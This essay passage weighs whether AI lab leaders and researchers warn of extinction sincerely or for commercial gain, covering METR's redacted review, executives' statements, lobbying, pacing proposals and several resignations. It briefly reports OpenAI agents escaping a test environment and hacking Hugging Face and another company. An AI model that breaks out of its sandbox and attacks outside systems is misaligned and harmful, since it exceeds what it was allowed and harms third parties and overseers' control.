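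The redactions still affect what outsiders can reasonably believe. METR could publish its analysis of an index of benchmark scores, which suggested that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. A careful reader of the public figures could conclude that not much had changed. METR had seen more evidence and was more confident, but could not fully explain why. It also admitted that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so outsiders had to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

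Six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR had argued against depending on that kind of trust. She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie outright, but thinks outsiders should be able to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions. Otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one, and a company can choose the friendly one. She also points out that labs learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what they publish, because sharing them privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. This makes redaction harder, since the details that would help a rival make its models safer may appear right beside the details that would help it make them more capable.

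Many safety advocates would accept Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions. Critics who blame its founders for publishing the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper can hardly complain that the company now keeps such work private. But the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and METR's account offers no way to separate the two motives.

METR also keeps secrets. Its confidentiality policy sorts information about labs, policy work and funding into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are working on. An evaluator probably can't get access without rules like these, but they mean that outsiders learn of a gap in the evidence only if METR reports it, as it has promised to do. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies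 had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the exceptions it had marked.

The November findings are also evidence against the idea that METR says what suits its host. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. He quotes a post on Cotra's own blog saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That is stronger than "plausible", the word used in METR's review. But the review covered the models Anthropic had in July, while Cotra was writing about the autumn, so the difference does not prove that METR's people are blunter when they speak for themselves.

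Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, wished it had redacted less, and endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. Anthropic said it redacted evidence to avoid speeding up rival developers, but that concern would not apply if members of Congress read the full evidence in confidence.

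## What company leaders have said, and when it paid them to say it

The people who run AI companies have more at stake in public opinion than any evaluator, and many have talked publicly about extinction for a decade or more, so readers can compare what they said with what they stood to gain at the time. If they raise the alarm to win sales or friendly regulation, they should sound more alarmed as those benefits become more likely. The people with the most to lose from a slowdown should sound the least worried if accelerationists dismiss the danger for profit.

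### The calm of the largest companies

In late 2024 a freelance journalist catalogued what the heads of the biggest technology companies had said about AI and extinction, and found that only one, Elon Musk, had expressed fear of it. Critics on the left, and later Republicans such as Ted Cruz, had described this fear as a Big Tech product. If they were right, many more chief executives should have expressed it, since nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms.

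Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI, though Microsoft's chief technology officer had signed that year's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, described AI's benefits as astounding in a letter to shareholders and did not mention extinction. When a television interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question. Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to a warning, saying that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

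The catalogue describes the industry in 2024, and it doesn't rule out a commercial motive at the smaller labs, whose leaders did warn of extinction. But Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. These companies, the labs' largest backers, mostly chose not to repeat the warnings, though they would have profited from doing so if fear sold the labs' products.

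Executives who sounded calm about AI may simply have doubted the danger, but there is some evidence that Mark Zuckerberg also had a business motive. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought along Facebook researchers including Yann LeCun. Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI. Zuckerberg evidently thought such fears were bad for business, but he probably also believed they were overblown, since two years later he called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid.

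Nvidia, Jensen Huang's company, gained more than any other, with its market value rising from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. When a *New Yorker* writer told Huang in 2023 that he dreaded humanity becoming obsolete, Huang replied, "I know how it works, so there's nothing there," and compared AI to a microwave oven. Yet according to the writer's profile of him, Huang also told an audience that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. By September 2026 he was talking openly about the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

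Huang's statements fit a chip maker's interest in having AI seen as powerful but not dangerous enough to limit, though his remark about learning is a partial exception. They also weaken the theory that labs use danger as advertising, because they show that an executive can promote AI's power without saying it might kill people.

LeCun is now among the most outspoken in accusing AI companies of spreading fear to capture regulators. He has had a business reason to be calm about AI risk throughout, first at Meta and then at his own company.

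### Sam Altman changes his message twice

In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said publicly that AI would probably destroy the world, but that some great companies would appear first. He had no AI lab to promote when he wrote the post, but within three months he was proposing one to Musk, who was rich and known to be afraid of AI. A cynic could therefore see the post as preparation for that pitch. Altman may also have been sincere, since plenty of people with nothing to sell had become worried after reading Nick Bostrom's bestseller on superintelligence, published the year before.

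Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023. By November he was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." The only downside he specified in his September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age", was upheaval in the labour market. When a Fox News interviewer later asked him what would happen if the tool decided to take over, Altman replied that people were already good at working with tools and institutions far more capable than any one person.

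Altman became cheerful once he had a product to sell, which is when he would have had the most reason to spread fear if fear attracted customers. This counts against the advertising theory. A more cynical theory fits better: fear helped him raise money from frightened donors, and calm later helped him keep regulators away. An honest change of mind also fits better, because ChatGPT mostly did what its users asked, and this reassured many people who had expected worse.

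In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and Altman told White House officials that AI development needed to slow as models grew more powerful. His statements in July don't show whether he was acting from real fear or embarrassment. Embarrassment is a possible motive because a call for rules across the industry presents one company's failure as a problem for every company.

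### Dario Amodei since 2013

Dario Amodei's record of concern is longer and steadier. On 27 October 2013, he joined a conversation about strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the danger of superintelligence. MIRI (2014) listed him as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Holden Karnofsky, who had called the meeting, says at the start of the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, that he often talked with Amodei and another participant about how bad MIRI's strategy was. Amodei therefore came as a critic, but he would hardly have argued about how best to address the danger if he had thought it imaginary.

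Dario Amodei moved into AI in 2014. In July 2017, on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, he said that he mainly worked on safety, in a team that so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race and hoped the labs could be brought to cooperate. Alexander adds a story from the *New Yorker*. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to executives there that a coalition of labs might eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. By Hedley's account, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how they would raise more money and win.

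That is close to what Amodei proposed in 2026, so he did not invent the idea to protect Anthropic, which did not exist in 2017. But he already held a belief that was convenient for a researcher at an AI company. *Conversation with Dario Amodei (2017)*, a summary of a talk with him that July, reports his view that the most valuable safety research also helps to solve present-day problems. He may well have been right.

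Amodei's tone has varied since then. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how good life with AI could be, partly to answer his reputation as a doomer. In January 2026 he returned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he complained that neither accelerationists nor safety advocates had given people something inspiring to fight for. Quartz wrote that this essay read partly like "a positioning statement".

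His opinion about slowing down changed more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares learning from those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says he changed his mind because AI had been helping to build better AI much faster since that summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do.

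Amodei's business interests had also changed. In 2023 Anthropic was raising money to catch up with OpenAI, and a general slowdown could have kept it behind. By September 2026 it was arguably ahead. This timing is the best evidence in his record for the charge that his warnings follow his business interests. But METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed suggests that the first of his reasons was real, whatever else influenced him.

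### What the companies lobbied for

An executive risks little by writing an essay, but a law can cost his company a lot of money. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, the first serious attempt in the United States to impose binding safety rules on the most powerful models. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement the year before. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The companies' opposition counts against the idea that their leaders had been spreading fear in order to get regulated.

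Anthropic's position was less clear. In an August 2026 post on X, Amodei described the company as "ambivalent" about SB 1047 and said it had objected that the bill's size threshold was too low. It did support SB 53, which California passed in 2025, and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Transparency laws of this kind require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents.

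In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. California's SB 53 is a poor example of such a law because, as Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, points out, it exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Amodei says Anthropic tries to design its proposals to slow the leading labs and help smaller rivals.

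A narrower version of Sacks's charge is still plausible. The exemption doesn't help Anthropic's most serious competitors, which are also very large companies. If Anthropic already publishes what a law requires, the law adds little to its burden and may add much more to a more secretive rival's.

Amodei's later proposals would go further. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models above a threshold of computing power should be independently tested for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and that the government should be able to block those that present unacceptable risks. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, describes this as a plan to restrict open-source AI and compares it to drug companies designing the approval process for generic drugs. The comparison has some force, because developers who publish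 a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot easily withdraw the model if officials later object.

But the government can also use such powers against Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two of its own models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay part of a release, but only after that. Amodei also says he wants lighter tests for models behind the frontier. A company that only wanted to hold back small competitors would have little reason to ask for rules that are strictest for its own best product.

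Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in 2026, is harder to defend. Mowshowitz found it stronger than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, a safety campaigner, thought some of the wording was intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI, and that the draft set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block it.

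In his August post, Amodei had counted it as progress that most of the industry had stopped pushing to override all state regulation without a federal replacement. Anthropic's draft did include a replacement. But if Calvin read it correctly, the company was asking for rules that would rarely stop it from doing anything, only months after its chief executive had called for the power to block models. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

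Start-ups would also be spared the state laws, so this isn't regulatory capture in the usual sense. Almost any large company would want this from the federal government, though it is an odd thing for a company to want if it fears its own products.

The gap between public statements and lobbying is widest at OpenAI. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. That same week Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Pachocki may be sincere, since he doesn't necessarily control the company's lobbying. If OpenAI were spreading fear in order to be regulated, it would not be fighting the audits.

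### Asking everyone to slow down

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. The signatories, who later numbered 1,386, included Amodei, Pachocki, the head of safety at Google DeepMind and Meta's chief scientist.

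The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so its employees were hardly defying their employer. Most of the signatories risked little by signing, so their signatures give outsiders little help in judging their motives. The signatures do show that many people whose shares gain from fast progress were willing to say in public that progress might become too fast.

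They explained that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither competed. The table gives an example with two labs and invented figures, in billions of dollars.

| What happens | One lab's profit | Its profit minus the harm it fears |
|---|---|---|
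| Both labs race | 10 | 4 |
| Both slow down | 8 | 7 |
| It slows down alone | 2 | −3 |
| It races alone | 14 | 9 |

The last column scores the outcomes for a lab that fears the harm. It would rather both labs slowed down (7) than both raced (4). But racing is better for it whatever its rival does. It gets 9 rather than 7 if the rival slows down, and 4 rather than −3 if the rival races. So it races and asks for rules, and can sincerely do both. Racing while warning is as consistent with a frightened lab as with a cynical one, though critics often present it as proof of hypocrisy.

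The middle column shows the payoffs for a lab that cares only about money. It makes 10 if both labs race and 8 if both slow down, so it has no reason to ask for a deal. But if slowing down together let both labs save on training costs and keep their subscribers, so that each made 12 instead of 8, this lab would want the same deal as a frightened one. A call for a joint slowdown is therefore good evidence of fear only if the slowdown would lose the labs money.

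Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that labs accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day.

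In August, Amodei wrote that pacing "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers". In September, he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant that no lab would lose ground to another. But he described a sacrifice in August and something much closer to the greedy lab's deal in September.

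Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini turned that suspicion into a legal claim on 18 September. They argue that the four companies agreed to progress more slowly than competition would require, which makes a paid subscription less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, notes that the subscribers trace the alleged coordination to the July statement. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

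Amodei's essay was public, and in it he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" so that the labs could discuss safety. Secret cartels do not usually publish their plans and ask for permission. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had already warned in June that antitrust law might prevent an agreed pause. Altman was less cautious and said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", so the calls did not win the companies the government favour they were supposedly seeking.

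Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to go public and filed its prospectus in October. Warnings before a share offering look suspicious if investors take danger as a sign that the technology is powerful. But the timing is also consistent with sincere concern, because the offering coincided with the Hugging Face attack and a sudden acceleration in AI research, either of which could have alarmed executives.

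### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted it. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

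Anthropic postponed one training run, but its other research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says he considers this a slight underestimate.

If research continued and the delay barely slowed progress towards dangerous capabilities, Anthropic probably also gave up much less than six weeks of commercial progress. That would make the delay weaker evidence of sincerity, although an expensive act can be strong evidence even if it achieves almost nothing. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the run would have started in November, because large projects often fall behind schedule for ordinary reasons.

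Anthropic made other changes that are harder to dismiss. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from teams working on more capable models to alignment and related projects. It also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up this wait while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

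Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the minimum Amodei wants in law, delayed it by 126. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving towards a hidden cliff in fog at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90. After reading about the 14-day wait, he raised the 50 to 85.

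Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, which had sold for $83 in the offering, rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on the news. If investors had thought the delay was expensive, the price should have fallen. But the rise is weak evidence that caution pays, because Amodei also proposed laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals, and other news may have moved the shares that morning.

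### Alexander's three arguments and Karpf's reply

That October, before the delay, Scott Alexander argued that the corporate-plot theory was "clearly false". His first argument was that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. Even if they are, a company could still exploit a fear it didn't invent.

Alexander's second argument is that the leaders now giving warnings gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. This is largely true of Amodei's concern about superintelligence, and he was already hoping for cooperation between labs in 2017. It is not true of his view on slowing down, since he says a slowdown made little sense as late as 2023. Altman gave a similar warning in 2015 and then spent several years playing it down. Early warnings are good evidence that a person believes in the danger, but much weaker evidence about why he mentions it in a particular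 month or prefers one remedy to another.

His third argument is that such a plot would be incredibly dumb, and the record supports him for most of this period. Anthropic's support for regulation drew an accusation from the White House's AI czar, and the call for a joint slowdown led to a lawsuit within a week. Amodei says that supporting SB 53 was politically perilous. But companies do sometimes carry out foolish plans, and this one looked less foolish by the end of 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and Anthropic would benefit greatly from a rule that made every lab do what it already does.

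Karpf (2026) had already made a criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that none of the three arguments addresses. Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says. But he argues that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf describes the plan as a set of proposals that all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise whenever they get in its way.

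"All" is too strong. Replying to Calvin, Amodei listed commercially costly things that Anthropic had done in the past year, including using aggressive filters against biological weapons, holding back its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive, but suspects that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. Still, they are better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's support for rules it already follows, because a company might want to impose such rules on its rivals out of either fear or ambition.

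Karpf's point about revision is well supported. Calvin's own list includes the third version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility, and he may sincerely believe that Anthropic does more good at the front of the race than it would by keeping its promise. But Anthropic made that promise to the public and then released itself from it.

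Karpf doubts that evaluators inside a lab can replace government enforcement. Bank supervisors have authority because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, given that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If they earn far less than the lab staff they work with, he expects them to eventually apply to Anthropic. Someone who trusts Amodei completely could still want the law to settle these matters, because Amodei might change his mind again or have a successor who doesn't share his fears.

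## People who gave up money or changed sides

Karpf questions how worried Amodei is about the dangers of AI, because Amodei would not delay a share offering over them. A few researchers went further and left a lab to speak about the dangers, and some risked most of what they owned. Their incentives changed on a known date, so outsiders can compare what they said before and after.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

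Hinton left Google in May 2023, after ten years there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and thought he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Google had paid $44 million to hire him and two students, so the money he gave up by leaving was probably small compared with what he had already earned.

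Hinton had begun to warn about AI before he resigned. That March he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, though until recently he had thought it was 20 to 50. Asked whether AI might wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable". Since leaving, he has been willing to give odds of a catastrophe, which Lichtenberg (2026) reports as 10 to 20 per cent in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. He seems to have changed his mind while Google was still paying him and spoken more freely after he left. This gives a little support to the charge that people with access understate the risk.

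Hinton gained a much larger audience, which grew again when he won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his early work on neural networks. Alexander counts him among the experts with no ties to a major AI company, but that has been true only since he resigned.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo risked far more. He joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on forecasting and governance, already known for predicting that powerful AI would arrive soon. In a discussion published in November 2023, he gave a median estimate of about four years until AI could do nearly all remote jobs. He resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

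OpenAI paid its employees partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. The units vested gradually, and an employee would normally expect to keep those she had already earned. But when she left, OpenAI asked her to sign a general release that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. She also had to promise not to reveal that the agreement existed. If she didn't sign within 60 days, OpenAI could cancel her vested units. It also controlled who could take part in the occasional sales where staff turned units into cash, so it could leave a critic with units she couldn't sell.

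The secrecy clause helped hide the arrangement because it barred everyone who signed from discussing it. Kokotajlo refused to sign, so he could talk about it. He wrote online that the equity he was giving up was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Vox reported on the agreements on 17 May 2024, a few days after the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that granted these powers and carried his signature. After that, he could no longer blame the clause on an error in one form, though he may have signed the documents without reading them closely.

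Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, though it never tied them to vested equity. One of its founders said in July 2024 that the company was removing those terms.

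Kokotajlo did not lose the money in the end, and Alexander says more carefully that refusing "could have cost him" $2 million. But Kokotajlo expected to lose it when he refused, which is what matters for judging his sincerity. He later founded the AI Futures Project, the group that estimated that Anthropic's training delay would achieve little. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had read the group's best-known scenario, so Kokotajlo gained access that few OpenAI employees have. But his message hardly changed. Two months after he resigned, he told reporters that AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2027, about what he had said while working at OpenAI.

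### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter on 9 February 2026. He had studied chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He wrote that "the world is in peril", from AI and biological weapons but also from a whole series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, at Anthropic and elsewhere. He said he might now study poetry, which would not obviously help him profit from his warning. But he made no specific accusation against the company, so his letter is better evidence that he was unhappy there than that Anthropic was unsafe.

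Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same week after two years as a researcher there. News reports often put the two resignations together, but Hitzig was objecting to the advertisements OpenAI had just begun to test in ChatGPT, so hers should not be counted as evidence about extinction risk. In the *New York Times*, she argued that users had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, and that advertising based on those disclosures could manipulate people in ways nobody yet understood. She had joined to help the company anticipate such problems and concluded that it had stopped asking about them. Neither she nor Sharma said how much money leaving had cost them.

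### Jacob Coxon's seven posts

Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026 and announced it on X that evening. Two early articles, by Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, and by Ough, give the day as Monday, which was the 7th. But Huamani (2026), writing for the Associated Press, gives it as Tuesday, and Forlini (2026) gives the date as the 8th. The ID of a post on X encodes the time of posting, and the ID of Coxon's post corresponds to just after 5 p.m. in California on the 8th. It was already Wednesday in London, so time zones do not explain the earlier date.

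He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said staff at OpenAI, where he had worked before, had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were racing anyway because they trusted nobody else to get there first. He added that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible phrases for the press but expressed fear in private. Forlini complained that he did not tell the public what to do about any of this, but his sixth post, quoted by paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, briefly suggested that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

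In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". paddo cites a report that he joined only in July, and critics who say he stayed six weeks. If they are right, he was further from vesting than he said. Either way, he gave up pay that he had not yet earned, unlike Kokotajlo.

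Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, so although he was right that he had no stake in Anthropic's share price, he did have a financial stake in the industry. He could profit from his own warning if frightening people makes AI companies look more valuable, but he would probably lose money if governments adopted the ban he suggested. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was afraid that pressure to race would make it do so later.

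Other colleagues besides Evan Hubinger also backed him. Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic and said he was writing in a personal capacity, added that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

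Senior employees usually own more shares, so if Marks is right, people at the labs who have more to lose from a slowdown tend to worry more. Self-interest would lead to the opposite pattern, unless fear raises the share price. But Anthropic's most senior people include its founders, who left OpenAI partly over safety, so the pattern may reflect who started the company rather than an effect of seniority.

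Coxon's main claim was about what people at the labs believe, and these colleagues were well placed to judge that. Their testimony is much weaker evidence that the belief is true, since they read the same research and talk to each other every day.

On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo wrote that this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, whereas Amodei proposed to keep training. Two months later, Anthropic delayed a training run.

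Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had once dismissed such fears as a product of Big Tech, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development, and according to Axios he called senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament that AI posed risks to national security.

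By 13 September the first post had drawn 169 million views. Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with much the same warning, had drawn about 6 million, and Sharma's about 1 million. paddo thinks people noticed Coxon because his colleagues confirmed what he said. Lichtenberg gives more weight to timing. By September Americans had turned against data centres, with 64 per cent in one poll saying that building them rapidly was not a good thing, so people were ready to listen to a warning about the companies behind them. He also mentions the "availability cascade", a term used by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the way a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

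### Whether it was a campaign

Sceptics noticed how smoothly the publicity went. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. Parker Thayer, a researcher quoted by Ough, called it the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. He pointed to donors with ties to both the safety movement and Anthropic, and asked why Coxon had come forward so close to the release of Sanders's bill.

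The early interview shows that Coxon planned his announcement with at least one newspaper. paddo calls this an ordinary press embargo that anyone with a message would arrange. That seems fair, since a man who believes that AI may kill everyone has reason to want good publicity.

A later allegation is more damaging. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, reposted a summary of a report by the news site Pirate Wires. The report's unnamed sources said DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted he was not working with any outside organisation. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with the announcement. Coxon could have hired the firm after the post spread, so his denial may have been true when he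 made it. But if the firm knew beforehand, he probably misled people about who was helping him, which is some reason to be warier of what he says about himself.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) gives a different account of Coxon's motives. He argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" before he joined either lab. He considers Coxon's fear heartfelt and the publicity orchestrated, and both can be true. If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon did not invent his fear to become famous in 2026, but he also did not discover it inside Anthropic, although many readers of the story assumed he did. His resignation would then be weaker evidence of what researchers see there. He would also be open to the criticism that safety advocates make of Anthropic's founders, because he spent three years making models more capable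 while believing that this was dangerous.

### From Epoch to Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett moved in the other direction. They had been researchers at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI and whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces where labs can train AI agents. Its stated goal was to automate all work, and it put its market at the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn each year.

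Mechanize's founders said that automation would make people enormously richer and that this would outweigh the harm of lost jobs. They also argued in an essay that inventions tend to appear once the conditions for them exist, whoever the inventors are. On this view, nobody can prevent full automation, and people can only choose whether to speed it up. Altman gave a similar defence for starting OpenAI. If this argument is right, Mechanize deserves little blame for the harms of automation but also little credit for the benefits.

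Safety advocates felt betrayed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the move more or less confirmed that Epoch's research had been contributing to work on more capable AI. Another critic complained that donors who wanted to reduce the risk of extinction had paid to train people who would go on to increase it.

It is less clear that the founders changed sides. Epoch had said openly that reducing extinction risk was not its purpose, though many people in the movement had assumed it was. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed at the nonprofit and, despite years of money from a safety funder, still supported faster development, partly so that his older relatives could benefit. He put the chance that AI would turn out badly for humanity at 15 per cent and worried more about concentrated power than about a violent takeover.

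Mechanize's founders also held their opinions before they owned shares in the company. In January 2024 Barnett published an essay against most of the analogies people use to argue that AI is dangerous. In the 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave a median of about 40 years for the development that Kokotajlo expected in four. He was still defending a timeline of several decades in the month Mechanize launched. An entrepreneur who tailored his forecasts to investors would be unlikely to predict such a long wait. The founders now profit if labs train more agents, so their future statements about risk deserve more suspicion than those they made at Epoch.

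### The trouble with counting departures

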